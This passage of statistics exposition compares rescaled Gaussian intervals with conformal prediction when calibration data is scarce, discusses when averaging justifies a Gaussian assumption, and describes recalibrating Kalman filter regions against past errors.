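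Data may also be too scarce to learn the shape of the noise distribution. With 20 held-out cases, a rescaled Gaussian can give a finite 99.9% interval, while conformal prediction can only return an infinite one. But the Gaussian interval assumes a tail shape that can't be checked with 20 cases. If the noise were exponential or heavy-tailed, the true value would fall outside the interval more than ten times as often as stated. A rescaled Gaussian is reasonable only when there is some outside reason to expect nearly Gaussian noise.

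Averages often provide such a reason, as the total of ten waiting times did in section 4. For a total of 100 waits, the loss is only 0.003 nats, and the Gaussian's 99.9% interval misses about 1.4 times as often as stated. The waits have to be close to independent, because an error that affects all of them, such as underestimating every wait on a busy day, does not average out.

Another option is to keep Gaussians inside the calculation and correct only the final intervals. For instance, a tracking system can run an ordinary Kalman filter and then recalibrate its reported regions against past errors. Consecutive tracking errors are usually correlated, so the conformal guarantee no longer holds exactly, and the regions need checking on later data.
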